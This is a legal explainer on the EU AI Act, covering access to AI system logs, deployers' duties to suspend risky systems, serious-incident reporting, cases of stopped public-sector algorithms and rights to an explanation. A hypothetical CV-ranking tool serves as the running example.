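### Who can obtain the logs

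Article 21(2) of the AI Act requires a provider to give the competent authority, on a reasoned request, access to the logs the provider controls. There is no parallel provision for deployers, but Article 26(12), in the text published by the European Commission, requires them to cooperate in any action the authorities take. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance also lets authorities demand relevant documents and data from operators, and the AI Act counts deployers as operators.

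Under the 2026 amendment, some companies could be made to keep logs for longer than six months. The Commission's AI Office now alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Article 75a(6) allows it to order the companies it supervises to keep all data and documents it needs to assess compliance. If an AI company sold a CV ranker built on its own model, the AI Office could order the company to stop deleting logs. An unrelated employer that used the ranker would remain under national supervision, and the Act gives national authorities no equally explicit power.

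The amendment also changed how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get records. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the old and new wording together. Previously, such a body could itself request documentation created or maintained under the Act, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must send its request to that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the records from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". But the new wording covers "any information or documentation", no longer mentions Annex III, and entitles the body to a machine-readable format.

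For an equality body investigating the CV ranker, the change adds a step while the six months are running. The effect may be small where national law already lets the body question employers directly, because Recital 36 of the amendment, on EUR-Lex, confirms that these bodies keep any such powers. If the records do not settle the matter, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The equality body must keep what it obtains confidential, so the applicant cannot count on seeing the log this way.

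The AI Act does not give courts the power to order disclosure of logs. The Commission proposed such a power in its 2022 draft AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Judges therefore depend on national rules of procedure. Some countries allow broad disclosure between the parties, while others require the applicant to identify the document fairly precisely. Applicants can also use the GDPR's right of access, at least for log entries about themselves.

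### What a log entry can and cannot answer

No law prescribes a format for the CV ranker's log. A reasonably detailed one might contain these two entries about the applicant in the example:

```
time        2028-01-10 09:32:07
event       applicant scored
version     ranker 4.2.1
vacancy     V-2231
applicant   A-08817
input       cv_08817.pdf
score       0.41
rank        187 of 212

time        2028-05-10 16:05:44
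event       status changed to "rejected"
vacancy     V-2231
applicant   A-08817
user        R-14
batch       207 applicants
```

The entries establish what score the applicant received, when, and which version of the software produced it. They also establish that someone using account R-14 rejected 207 people in one action.

The logs do not show whether the recruiter considered anything besides the rank. If the software also logged every time someone opened a CV, the lack of an entry for this one would suggest that nobody had read it, but the recruiter might have read a printed copy. An entry showing that the file was open for forty seconds would not prove that its contents affected the decision.

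The entries also do not explain the score of 0.41. Storing the text that the software extracted from the CV would help a reviewer see whether it had missed half the content because of an unusual layout. The version number is useful only if the vendor can still run that version. Testing whether the ranker disadvantages a group would take many entries, as well as information about who belongs to the group, which employers often do not have.

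### When a log cannot support a legal finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this difficulty into a general criterion for yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether a human could have intervened in a particular decision. Such a finding can be made from a record only if some procedure leads from the record's contents to the correct answer. Janssen argues that the record must therefore label events by the relevant legal category, for instance by marking a file as health data, and must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether someone's authority was valid at the time.

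A log that lists only actions, times and permissions lacks these labels and relations. It may still meet the recording duty, because Article 12 does not on its face require them. Janssen therefore puts more weight on Article 14, which covers human oversight. A record that does not show whether a human was able to intervene is not evidence that effective oversight was possible in that case.

The argument matters most for AI agents. Suppose an employer uses one agent to manage staff records and another to draw up shortlists for internal vacancies. The first has permission to read sick-leave files, and the second has permission to send names to managers. Every action in the log is permitted, but the employer has broken its own rules if information from a sick-leave file affected the shortlist. Applied to the two agents, Janssen's four test questions look like this:

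| Question | What a bare log contains | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | A message went out | The type of data in the message and whether the channel was external |
| Did sick-leave information reach the shortlist? | One agent read a file and another sent a list | A link that traces the list back to its sources, with labels for both |
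| Could a human have stopped the message? | The agent sent it at 02:14 | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Was the agent's authority valid when it acted? | The agent used its access | When someone granted or withdrew the authority, and what it covered |

Even with all these additions, a record would not capture what happened inside a model, and an agent's summary can destroy the trail from source to result. The record would also miss information that a person read on one screen and typed into another. Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since someone can falsify or mislabel a well-structured record. The criterion also excludes questions about patterns over many decisions, including discrimination, so it does not help to show whether the CV ranker is fair.

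Within those limits the argument is sound, but it is close to true by definition, because Janssen assumes a log that lacks the necessary information and then shows that nobody can recover that information from it. Its practical importance depends on how little real logs record, and Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if they already contained the labels and relations. A planned experiment, which has no results yet, would give the same cases to three panels of experts. One panel would get a plain action log, another a log that also traces where information came from, and the third a fully labelled record. The criterion would fail if the panel with the plain log did about as well on questions about relations as the panel with the labelled record.

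Courts also rarely decide a case on a log alone. They can question the recruiter, read emails and draw inferences. Janssen writes that an inadequate record can "raise a suspicion" but not establish a finding, and in a discrimination case a well-founded suspicion may be enough to shift the burden of proof. The entry showing 207 rejections in one action does not prove that nobody considered the applicant, but the employer would have to explain it.

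### The state of the standards

Two draft standards deal with what a log should contain. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems in general. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft sorts the events that should trigger an entry into three groups: operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, which includes manual interventions. It also separates required from recommended information and sets rules on third-party access. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

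The European draft standard prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), builds on the international one and ties it to Article 12. It has parts on storage and retention, on events that help deployers monitor a system, and on continually reassessing which events to log. Like the other standards, it is mainly for providers, and an employer would not meet its duty under Article 26(6) just by following it.

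Logging the triggers for manual interventions could fill part of the gap in the sample log, because overrides would be recorded. But a recruiter who read the CV carefully and agreed with the ranking would not have intervened, and might leave the same record as one who never opened the CV. An employer that wants to distinguish the two would probably have to ask its vendor for a field for recruiters' reasons.

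Neither standard was final in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft. The European one had only reached the enquiry stage, at which national members comment, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* dates that step to 28 May. The quality-management standard EN 18286, part of a broader suite (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), is further along. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European logging standard will need a similar published decision before providers that follow it get that presumption.

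CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision, meant to save time, that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. The drafters then deal with comments in the next version, so if the logging draft takes this route, objections to its retention rules may have no effect on the first edition. Outsiders may also find the work hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, concerns this problem. Only sample pages of the logging drafts are free to read, so an employer negotiating log access with a vendor in 2027 may have to buy a draft to find out what the standard is likely to require.

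## When a user must suspend a system, and what happened when systems were stopped

Suppose an HR manager finds in the CV ranker's logs that it puts 20% of male applicants in its top group, but only 12% of female applicants. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, the employer may have to stop using the ranker and report the problem to the vendor and the market surveillance authority. This duty starts with the rest of Article 26 in December 2027, so no one has yet had to suspend a system under it. The evidence on how such stops work comes from older cases, in which courts, regulators, ministers and sometimes the users stopped public bodies' systems for other reasons.

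### What triggers the duty

The European Commission's text of Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

"Reason to consider" seems to be a low threshold. Article 79 requires an authority to evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. The deployer's duty omits the word "sufficient", and the deployer only needs reason to consider that the system *may* present a risk. The employer therefore does not have to prove that the ranker is biased or wait for an applicant to complain. The Act does not specify how much evidence the employer needs.

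The test is probably objective, so an employer whose logs show a large gap between men and women has reason to consider a risk even if nobody has read the logs. Otherwise an employer could escape the duty by not monitoring. Information from outside should count too. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system non-compliant must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform deployers where applicable. An employer that receives such a notice can hardly claim it had no reason for concern.

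The duty covers only risks from use in accordance with the instructions. Suppose the instructions limit the ranker to CVs in English, but the employer also feeds it CVs in Polish, which get low scores. The employer is in breach of Article 26(1) and must stop. But the wording of Article 26(5) does not require it to suspend the ranker or notify anyone. This is odd, because the regulator may never hear about a mistake that other employers are probably making too. A cautious employer would notify anyway, since it will often be unclear at first whether the system or the employer's misuse caused the problem.

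The phrase "without undue delay" applies to the notice, and suspension has no separate deadline. The most natural reading is that the employer must suspend use promptly, without waiting for the vendor to reply. The duty concerns "the use of that system", which suggests that the employer must stop using the ranker for all vacancies. It is less clear whether the employer could keep using it for warehouse jobs, for example, if it had checked and found the gap only among applicants for office jobs.

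Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU governance rules fulfil the monitoring obligation by complying with those rules. The exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank that finds a risk presumably still has to suspend the system.

### Whether discrimination counts as a risk

Article 79(1) takes its definition of risk from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance for products. A product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests more than is "reasonable and acceptable", given its purpose and the ways in which people normally or foreseeably use it. These interests include health and safety, consumer protection, the environment, public security and other public interests that the relevant product law protects.

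The list does not include discrimination, but Article 79(1) applies the definition to AI systems in so far as they present risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right under the EU's Charter, so a CV ranker that discriminates can present a risk even though it cannot physically injure anyone.

The degree of discrimination that is "reasonable and acceptable" is harder to define. People accept some danger from a power saw because it would be useless if it could not cut, but EU equality law is much stricter about direct discrimination. If the ranker deducted points from applicants for being women, no amount would be acceptable, except for the rare jobs in which sex is a genuine requirement. A ranker that rewards unbroken careers may disadvantage women without using their sex. The rules on indirect discrimination allow this if the criterion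 is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, and the HR manager may need legal advice to know whether it is. The duty to suspend applies once there is reason to consider that there may be a risk, so the employer should probably suspend the ranker while it finds out.

The definition concerns the product as a whole, so one bad rejection would not normally meet it unless the rejection revealed a fault that would also affect other applicants.

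The statistics can also be inconclusive. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the ranker puts 20 men and 12 women in the top group. Even if the ranker treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance in about one hiring round in eight. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same percentages, it would arise in about one round in a million. A small employer may therefore have only weak evidence that a ranker treats men and women differently, even when a large employer using the same ranker has strong evidence.

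EU law sets no numerical threshold for such gaps. US agencies have long used the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example it is three-fifths, but a ratio based on small numbers can still be unreliable. The vendor can assess the gap better because it can pool results from many customers. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to pass relevant information to the provider for its monitoring after sale, so a small employer's figures may be useful even if they prove little alone.

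### Serious incidents

A serious incident has already caused harm. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

| | Suspension duty | Incident duty |
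|---|---|---|
| When it arises | The deployer has reason to consider that use may result in a risk | The deployer has identified a serious incident |
| Whom the deployer informs | The provider or distributor, and the authority | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| How quickly | Without undue delay | Immediately |
| Whether the deployer must stop | Yes | Not stated |

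An incident will usually give the deployer reason to suspend the system, but there can be reason to suspend it without an incident. For example, if the employer tests the ranker on old applications before using it for a real vacancy and finds a serious bias, there may be a risk but no incident.

The provider must report an incident to the authorities under Article 73 within 15 days of the date when it or, where applicable, the deployer learned of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

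In September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline, the Commission published draft guidance on which incidents must be reported. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft makes a breach of fundamental rights reportable only if it is serious and affects many people. The Act's definition has no such limit, so the draft is more lenient to companies than the Act. One of the draft's examples of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Under the draft, rejecting a single applicant because of ethnicity would not be reportable, but it could still be a reason to suspend the system if it showed that the system would treat others the same way.

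The draft is strict in other respects. An incident may have to be reported even if a recruiter considered the system's score before rejecting the applicant, because the system can cause harm indirectly through a human. The draft takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours for deployers. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer, so an employer could have to write the incident report itself. Article 73 lets it send an incomplete version first.

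The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to Freshfields, the draft's examples of such alterations include changes to log files and decision-making algorithms. A vendor that corrects its ranker before telling the authorities could therefore break the law, even if it meant to help.

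Under the 2026 amendment, a vendor that built the ranker on its own general-purpose model reports to the Commission's AI Office, while the employer reports to its national authority. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the vendor or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the applicants live.

### What a regulator can order

A regulator can also stop an AI system that presents a risk, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*. The regulator evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the regulator must require the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The regulator sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days or the period in the relevant product law, whichever is shorter.

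The European Union's market surveillance regulation usually requires the authority to give the operator at least ten working days to comment before it imposes a measure. If the matter is urgent, the authority can act first, but must then hear the operator and review the measure promptly. If the operator gets the minimum time to comment and the maximum time to correct the problem, five weeks could pass between the authority's warning and the correction. The evaluation before the warning has no deadline.

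These orders are mainly designed for providers, since an employer cannot retrain a vendor's ranker. They still affect the employer, because recalling an AI system can mean taking it out of service or disabling it on customers' computers. The employer could not refuse to let the vendor switch the ranker off, because it has a duty to cooperate under Article 26(12). An authority could probably also address an order to the employer directly, since the power to require corrective action under the market surveillance regulation covers deployers too. Authorities can also inspect business premises without notice, though national law may require them to ask a court first.

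If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning or restricting the system on the national market. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also take appropriate steps against the system.

The European Commission's *Article 82* covers systems that comply with the Act and still present a risk. For example, the vendor may have used good data, documented everything and tested the ranker carefully, but the ranker still marks down people who took time off to care for relatives. The authority must consult the body that protects the rights concerned, then require the operator to remove the risk within a period the authority may set. The 15-day limit does not apply. The Commission then decides whether the national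 measure is justified.

The employer's duty to suspend the ranker depends on risk, so a certificate or a CE mark is no reason to keep using it. The employer does not have to work out whether the vendor broke any rule.

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act, including an applicant or a recruiter, can also complain to the authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Article 87 extends the EU's protection for whistleblowers to people who report infringements, which should help a recruiter whose employer ignores a warning about the ranker.

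### Two cases where a deployer must stop without a risk

Under Article 26(8), public authorities and EU institutions that plan to use a high-risk system must not use it if they find that it is missing from the EU database in which it should be registered, and they must tell the provider or distributor. A city council that wants to buy a CV ranker therefore has to check the database first, however well the ranker works. The duty is written for systems that the council is considering. It is less clear what the council must do if it discovers after a year of use that the ranker isn't registered, though continuing to use it would be hard to defend.

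Article 26(10) covers police searches of recorded images or other biometric data for a particular suspect or convicted person. Before such a search, or at most 48 hours later, the police must request permission from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. They do not need permission for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it.

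Article 26(10) is more specific than the general suspension duty, since it covers both what must stop and what must happen to the data. But the police may have searched for up to two days before asking for authorisation, and may already have questioned someone because of a match. The article does not deal with what they learned from that person, which is a matter for criminal procedure.

### Resuming use and past decisions

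The word "suspend" implies that use can resume, but Article 26(5) does not state when, and it does not require the authority's permission. The employer can presumably resume once it no longer has reason to consider that the ranker presents a risk, for instance because a new version from the vendor shows no gap in a test on old applications. The vendor's written assurance that its own tests found nothing would be weaker evidence, especially if the gap still appeared in the employer's logs. If the authority has opened an evaluation, the employer would be unwise to decide alone.

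An organisation that suspends a system also needs another way to do the work. A company with two vacancies can read the CVs by hand, but a welfare office that has cut its staff because software sorts the cases may be unable to pay people on time without it. Article 26(5) makes no exception for organisations in this position and does not require them to have a substitute ready. Organisations that depend heavily on a system therefore have a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt when there is evidence against it.

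The Act does not address past decisions. If the ranker wrongly ranked women too low for a year, Article 26(5) does not require the employer to reopen their applications or even tell them that it has stopped using the system. The women would have to rely on discrimination or data-protection law, which is difficult for someone who does not know there was a problem. The employer may also have deleted the logs by the time they find out. An employer that suspends a system because of possible discrimination should at least stop deleting the logs, because it may need them too.

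### The US rule for federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, takes a different approach in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. As under the EU Act, human oversight alone does not take a system out of this class.

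Agencies had 365 days to document that they followed minimum practices, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring for adverse effects and staff training. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. OMB also requires a plan for suspending high-impact AI that is not performing well enough until the agency brings it into compliance. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the AI.

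| | EU, Article 26(5) | US, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Public and private deployers of high-risk systems | Federal agencies, apart from the intelligence community |
| Why | The system may present a risk, even if it complies | The use does not comply, even if no risk has appeared |
| When use can resume | Not stated | When the use complies |
| Exceptions | No general waiver | Waivers and limited pilots |

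The US rule is easier to apply, because an agency can more easily check whether it has done an impact assessment than judge whether a level of discrimination is acceptable. But an agency can complete all the required practices and still have a harmful system, which is why the separate requirement on poor performance matters.

The rule also has two large exceptions. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must reassess the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and approved by the officer. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", and the agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

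The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had not finished, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had also reclassified uses of AI. This may have corrected earlier mistakes, but reclassifying is also a way to avoid the duty to stop using the software. If an agency official determines that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact is not, the official must document the determination and the agency must publish a summary. OMB can ask to see the determination, but the decision is the agency's.

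### Six stopped systems

None of the six systems below was stopped because of the AI Act or the US memorandum. All six were run by public bodies, partly because outsiders can see more of what public bodies do. Journalists can request documents from a ministry and campaigners can take it to court, but a private employer can switch off a CV ranker, or keep a bad one running for years, without telling anyone. The cases therefore don't show how often users stop faulty systems. They probably exaggerate how often outsiders cause a stop, since stops that involve a lawsuit or a newspaper are much easier to find.

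| System | In use | Who stopped it | People already affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK visa-sorting tool | 2015 to 2020 | The Home Office, during a court challenge | No known general review of refusals |
| SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system | 2014 to 2020 | A court in The Hague | The judgment ordered no review of individual cases |
| Austria's jobseeker scoring | Trials from 2018 | The data-protection authority, in 2020 | The system never reached regular national use |
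| Dutch student-grant checks | 2012 to 2023 | The education minister | Repayments to more than 10,000 people |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A pilot in 2023 | The city | No known review of pilot cases |
| Sweden's parental-benefit fraud scoring | 2013 to 2025 | The social insurance agency, during a regulator's inquiry | No known general review |

The UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red streams, partly by nationality. Applications in the red stream got more scrutiny and took longer. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and that past refusals fed into later risk ratings, so a nationality with many refusals would go on getting more. In August 2020, before the court had ruled, the Home Office stopped using the tool and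 promised to redesign the process, but it did not accept the claimants' case. The court therefore did not decide whether the tool was unlawful.

SyRI combined data from several Dutch public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. Civil-society groups and a trade union federation challenged the law behind it. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that this law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because it made the system too hard to check. The court saw a risk of discrimination and could not judge whether the safeguards were good enough without insight into the risk model, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government did not appeal. Residents had no right to be notified automatically when the system flagged them, so some may still not know.

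Austria's public employment service wanted to divide jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and concentrate expensive support on the middle group. A published version of the model subtracted points for being a woman, and women with care duties lost more. Researchers and digital-rights groups criticised this, but the data-protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020 mainly because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. A court overturned the ban that December. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The service did not launch the system nationally in the meantime.

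In all three cases, the organisation thought it could lawfully keep using the system. The suspension duty has the same weakness, because the deployer is the first to assess its own system. An employer that sincerely believes its ranker is fair will not suspend it, so the duty will help only if an authority later checks the employer's judgment.

The clearest example is Sweden's social insurance agency, which used software to choose which claims for parental benefit to investigate for fraud. In 2018, a government inspectorate criticised the system for not treating people equally, and the agency disputed the analysis. In November 2024, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the system disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency withdrew it in 2025,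 about seven years after the inspectorate's criticism, while the data-protection authority was looking into it. If Article 26(5) had applied in 2018, the inspectorate's report would probably have been enough reason to suspend the system, since the agency would have needed only reason to consider that there might be a risk.

Amsterdam stopped its system, Smart Check, much sooner. It was meant to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look. Rotterdam had already suspended an older welfare-fraud model in 2021, after the city's audit office criticised it, and Amsterdam set out to build a fairer one. Its developers found that an early version wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, and adjusted the training data. In the 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers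 at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it in November 2023.

Amsterdam was well placed to stop its system. It had measured bias before the pilot and continued to measure it, it still had caseworkers who could do the job, and few people depended on the system yet. These conditions may matter more than the wording of any duty. However, applicants were not necessarily better off afterwards, because caseworkers can also be biased and their decisions are harder to test.

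### The students who got their money back

The Dutch student-grant case shows how much a government can do for people already affected by a system that has been stopped. Students who lived away from home used to get a larger grant, and the education agency DUO used risk scores to decide which of them to check, for example through home visits. The scores were based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The minister halted their use in June 2023, after journalists reported that students with a migration background were greatly overrepresented among those accused of fraud.

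An outside investigation found in 2024 that the checks had discriminated indirectly. The government apologised, then set aside EUR 61 million to return grants and fines to more than 10,000 current and former students. It did not require each of them to prove that they had lived away from home, so some who had broken the rules presumably got money back too. This is a consequence of repairing a biased selection process, because a student who broke the rules may still have been caught only because the scoring singled out people like them.

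Article 26(5) would not have required any of these repayments. It might not have required stopping the system either, since a score based on a few fixed criteria may be too simple to count as AI under the Act.

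## What an affected person may be told about a decision

Women whom a CV ranker places too low can challenge their rejections only if they know that the employer used it and how it affected their applications. EU law provides three entitlements to such information. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system on them. Article 86 of the Act lets an applicant ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets someone subject to a solely automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

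| | Notice: AI Act, Article 26(11) | Explanation: AI Act, Article 86 | Access: GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim it | Anyone about whom an Annex III system makes a decision or helps to make one | Anyone whom a decision based on an Annex III system's output affects significantly and, in their own view, adversely | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
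| When | Without asking; the Act sets no time | On request, after the decision; the Act sets no deadline for the reply | On request, at any time; the reply is normally due within a month |
| Against whom | The deployer | The deployer | The controller, which decides why and how to process the data |
| What they learn | That the deployer uses a high-risk system on them | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for them |

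The notice can be very short. Under Recital 93 of the Act, it should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding, so a sentence in the job advertisement might be enough.

The GDPR entitlement is the only one of the three that clearly applies today. Articles 13 and 14 also require organisations to give the same information without being asked, around the time they collect the data. The Commission's proposed GDPR reform of November 2025 would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer might try to use this to refuse a request from an applicant who is collecting evidence for a discrimination claim.

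### The conditions of Article 86

The most detailed study of Article 86 is Wendehorst and Dorffner's 2025 legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*. The European Parliament added the article in June 2023. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained a similar provision. The article was meant to fill a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR, which did not help people when a human took part in the decision but relied on the machine. The Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023, before the AI Act became law, by reading Article 22 more broadly in *SCHUFA*.

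**The decision must be based on the system's output.** Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must reach further than Article 22, since otherwise it would add nothing. They read it as covering any use that by its nature can substantially influence the result. The applicant whose CV nobody opened meets both tests. If the recruiter reads every CV with the score beside it, the applicant probably meets only the broader one. The broader reading seems better, because a recital cannot take away a right that the article grants.

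**The system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III.** Article 86 therefore does not cover AI in regulated products, such as a medical device that affects a patient's treatment. It also expressly excludes safety components in critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2). Most scholars also exclude systems that the provider has validly taken out of the high-risk class through the filter in Article 6(3). Wendehorst and Dorffner agree, but say the deployer cannot rely on the same argument about its own use. On their view, an employer that says its recruiters used the ranker only to put the CVs in order must still give an explanation describing that use.

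**The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** A decision has a legal effect if it creates, removes or changes someone's legal position, as refusing a benefit does. Rejecting a job applicant usually has a similarly significant effect, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

**The person must consider the impact adverse.** The impact must be on their health, safety or fundamental rights, but as the provision is worded, they decide whether it is adverse. An applicant does not have to prove discrimination before asking whether there was any. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the prevailing view is that legal effects must also be negative, so a successful applicant who is curious about their score probably has no claim.

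**Other laws may restrict the right or already provide it.** Article 86(2) allows exceptions in EU or national law, which could let the police withhold details of an investigation. Under Article 86(3), the article applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the right elsewhere. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. The Platform Work Directive also contains a duty to explain. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the main remaining value of Article 86 is the duty to explain the system's role, which the GDPR does not mention separately.

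The applicant must ask for an explanation, but can ask in any form, including orally. The employer does not have to set up a special channel, but it breaches Article 86 if people cannot reliably contact it. Someone who only suspects that the employer used a ranker is in a weaker position. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that the organisation should have to give some account of how it decided if there are objective signs of such use, including how common it is in the sector, but Article 86 does not require this.

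### Whether Article 86 already applies

The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules in Article 6 and the deployer's duties in Article 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which still applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date.

On one reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) supports this, since it confirms the general date and gives reasons for moving only the three sections. Two law firms describe the amendment similarly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* states that obligations it does not specifically address keep their dates, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) calls the postponement selective. In October, the online edition of the Act in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article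 86* still gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. This evidence is not strong, because neither recital 40 nor the law firms' general statements deal with Article 86, and the online date may simply follow from the chapter the article is in.

On the other reading, the right cannot operate yet, because it depends on a "high-risk AI system" and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a scholarly survey from October, takes this view, concluding that the right's practical reach follows the high-risk timetable. An advocate of the earlier date could answer that Annex III is already published, so anyone can see which systems Article 86 refers to. But it would be odd for applicants to have a right to an explanation sixteen months before employers must tell them that such a system is being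 used.

Article 111(2), which exempts older, unchanged systems, also supports the later date and may matter more than the argument about classification. It exempts them from the whole of "this Regulation", including Article 86, and every CV ranker in use today reached the market before December 2027. An applicant could not easily avoid the exemption by arguing that the ranker is not yet legally high-risk, because Article 86 would then not apply to it either.

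A private employer that rejects someone in December 2026 therefore probably owes no explanation under Article 86, even if the article formally applies. The applicant's best counterargument is that recital 39 describes the exemption as relief for providers and does not mention the rights of affected persons. No court has decided the point yet. The Commission has a general duty to issue guidelines, but these might not settle it either, because Article 96 lists Article 26 among their subjects but not Article 86.

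The exemption will still matter after December 2027. Two applicants rejected on the same day could have different rights because one employer uses an old, unchanged ranking system and the other uses a new one. Applicants will rarely know whether an old or a new system scored them.

### If the employer refuses

The fines for deployers described earlier cover only breaches of the provisions listed in Article 99(4). An employer that fails to give notice risks such a fine because the list includes Article 26. The penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law, since Article 86 is not listed.

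Member states can't leave a refusal to explain a decision unpunished. Article 99(1) requires them to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, though these can be warnings or other non-monetary measures. Wendehorst and Dorffner think a country could even rely on damages alone, but only if people could actually obtain them. If an employer gives neither notice nor explanation, the authority could fine it for the missing notice and treat the refusal to explain as an aggravating factor.

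The 2026 amendment created an exception for systems supervised by the AI Office. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 75c(4) lets the Office fine an operator it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). The Office supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An AI company that ranked its own job applicants with a tool built on its own model could therefore be fined as heavily for refusing to explain a rejection as for breaching Article 26. An unrelated employer that bought the same tool could face such a fine only if national law allowed it.

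The GDPR is stricter. An organisation that refuses to give a person the information required by Article 15 can be fined up to EUR 20 million or 4% of its turnover, whichever is higher, and people who prove they suffered distress can claim compensation.

The AI Act has no such rule on compensation. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that under Austrian law a person can still sue for the explanation. To recover a financial loss, a refused borrower would have to show that the bank breached Article 86, that the missing explanation kept them from challenging the refusal, and that the challenge would have succeeded. Consumer conciliation is cheaper than suing but generally requires a contract, which a refused borrower does not have. A public body can be harder to pursue than a bank, because if it does not answer, there may be no decision to appeal. Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend a specific remedy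 modelled on Austria's freedom of information law.

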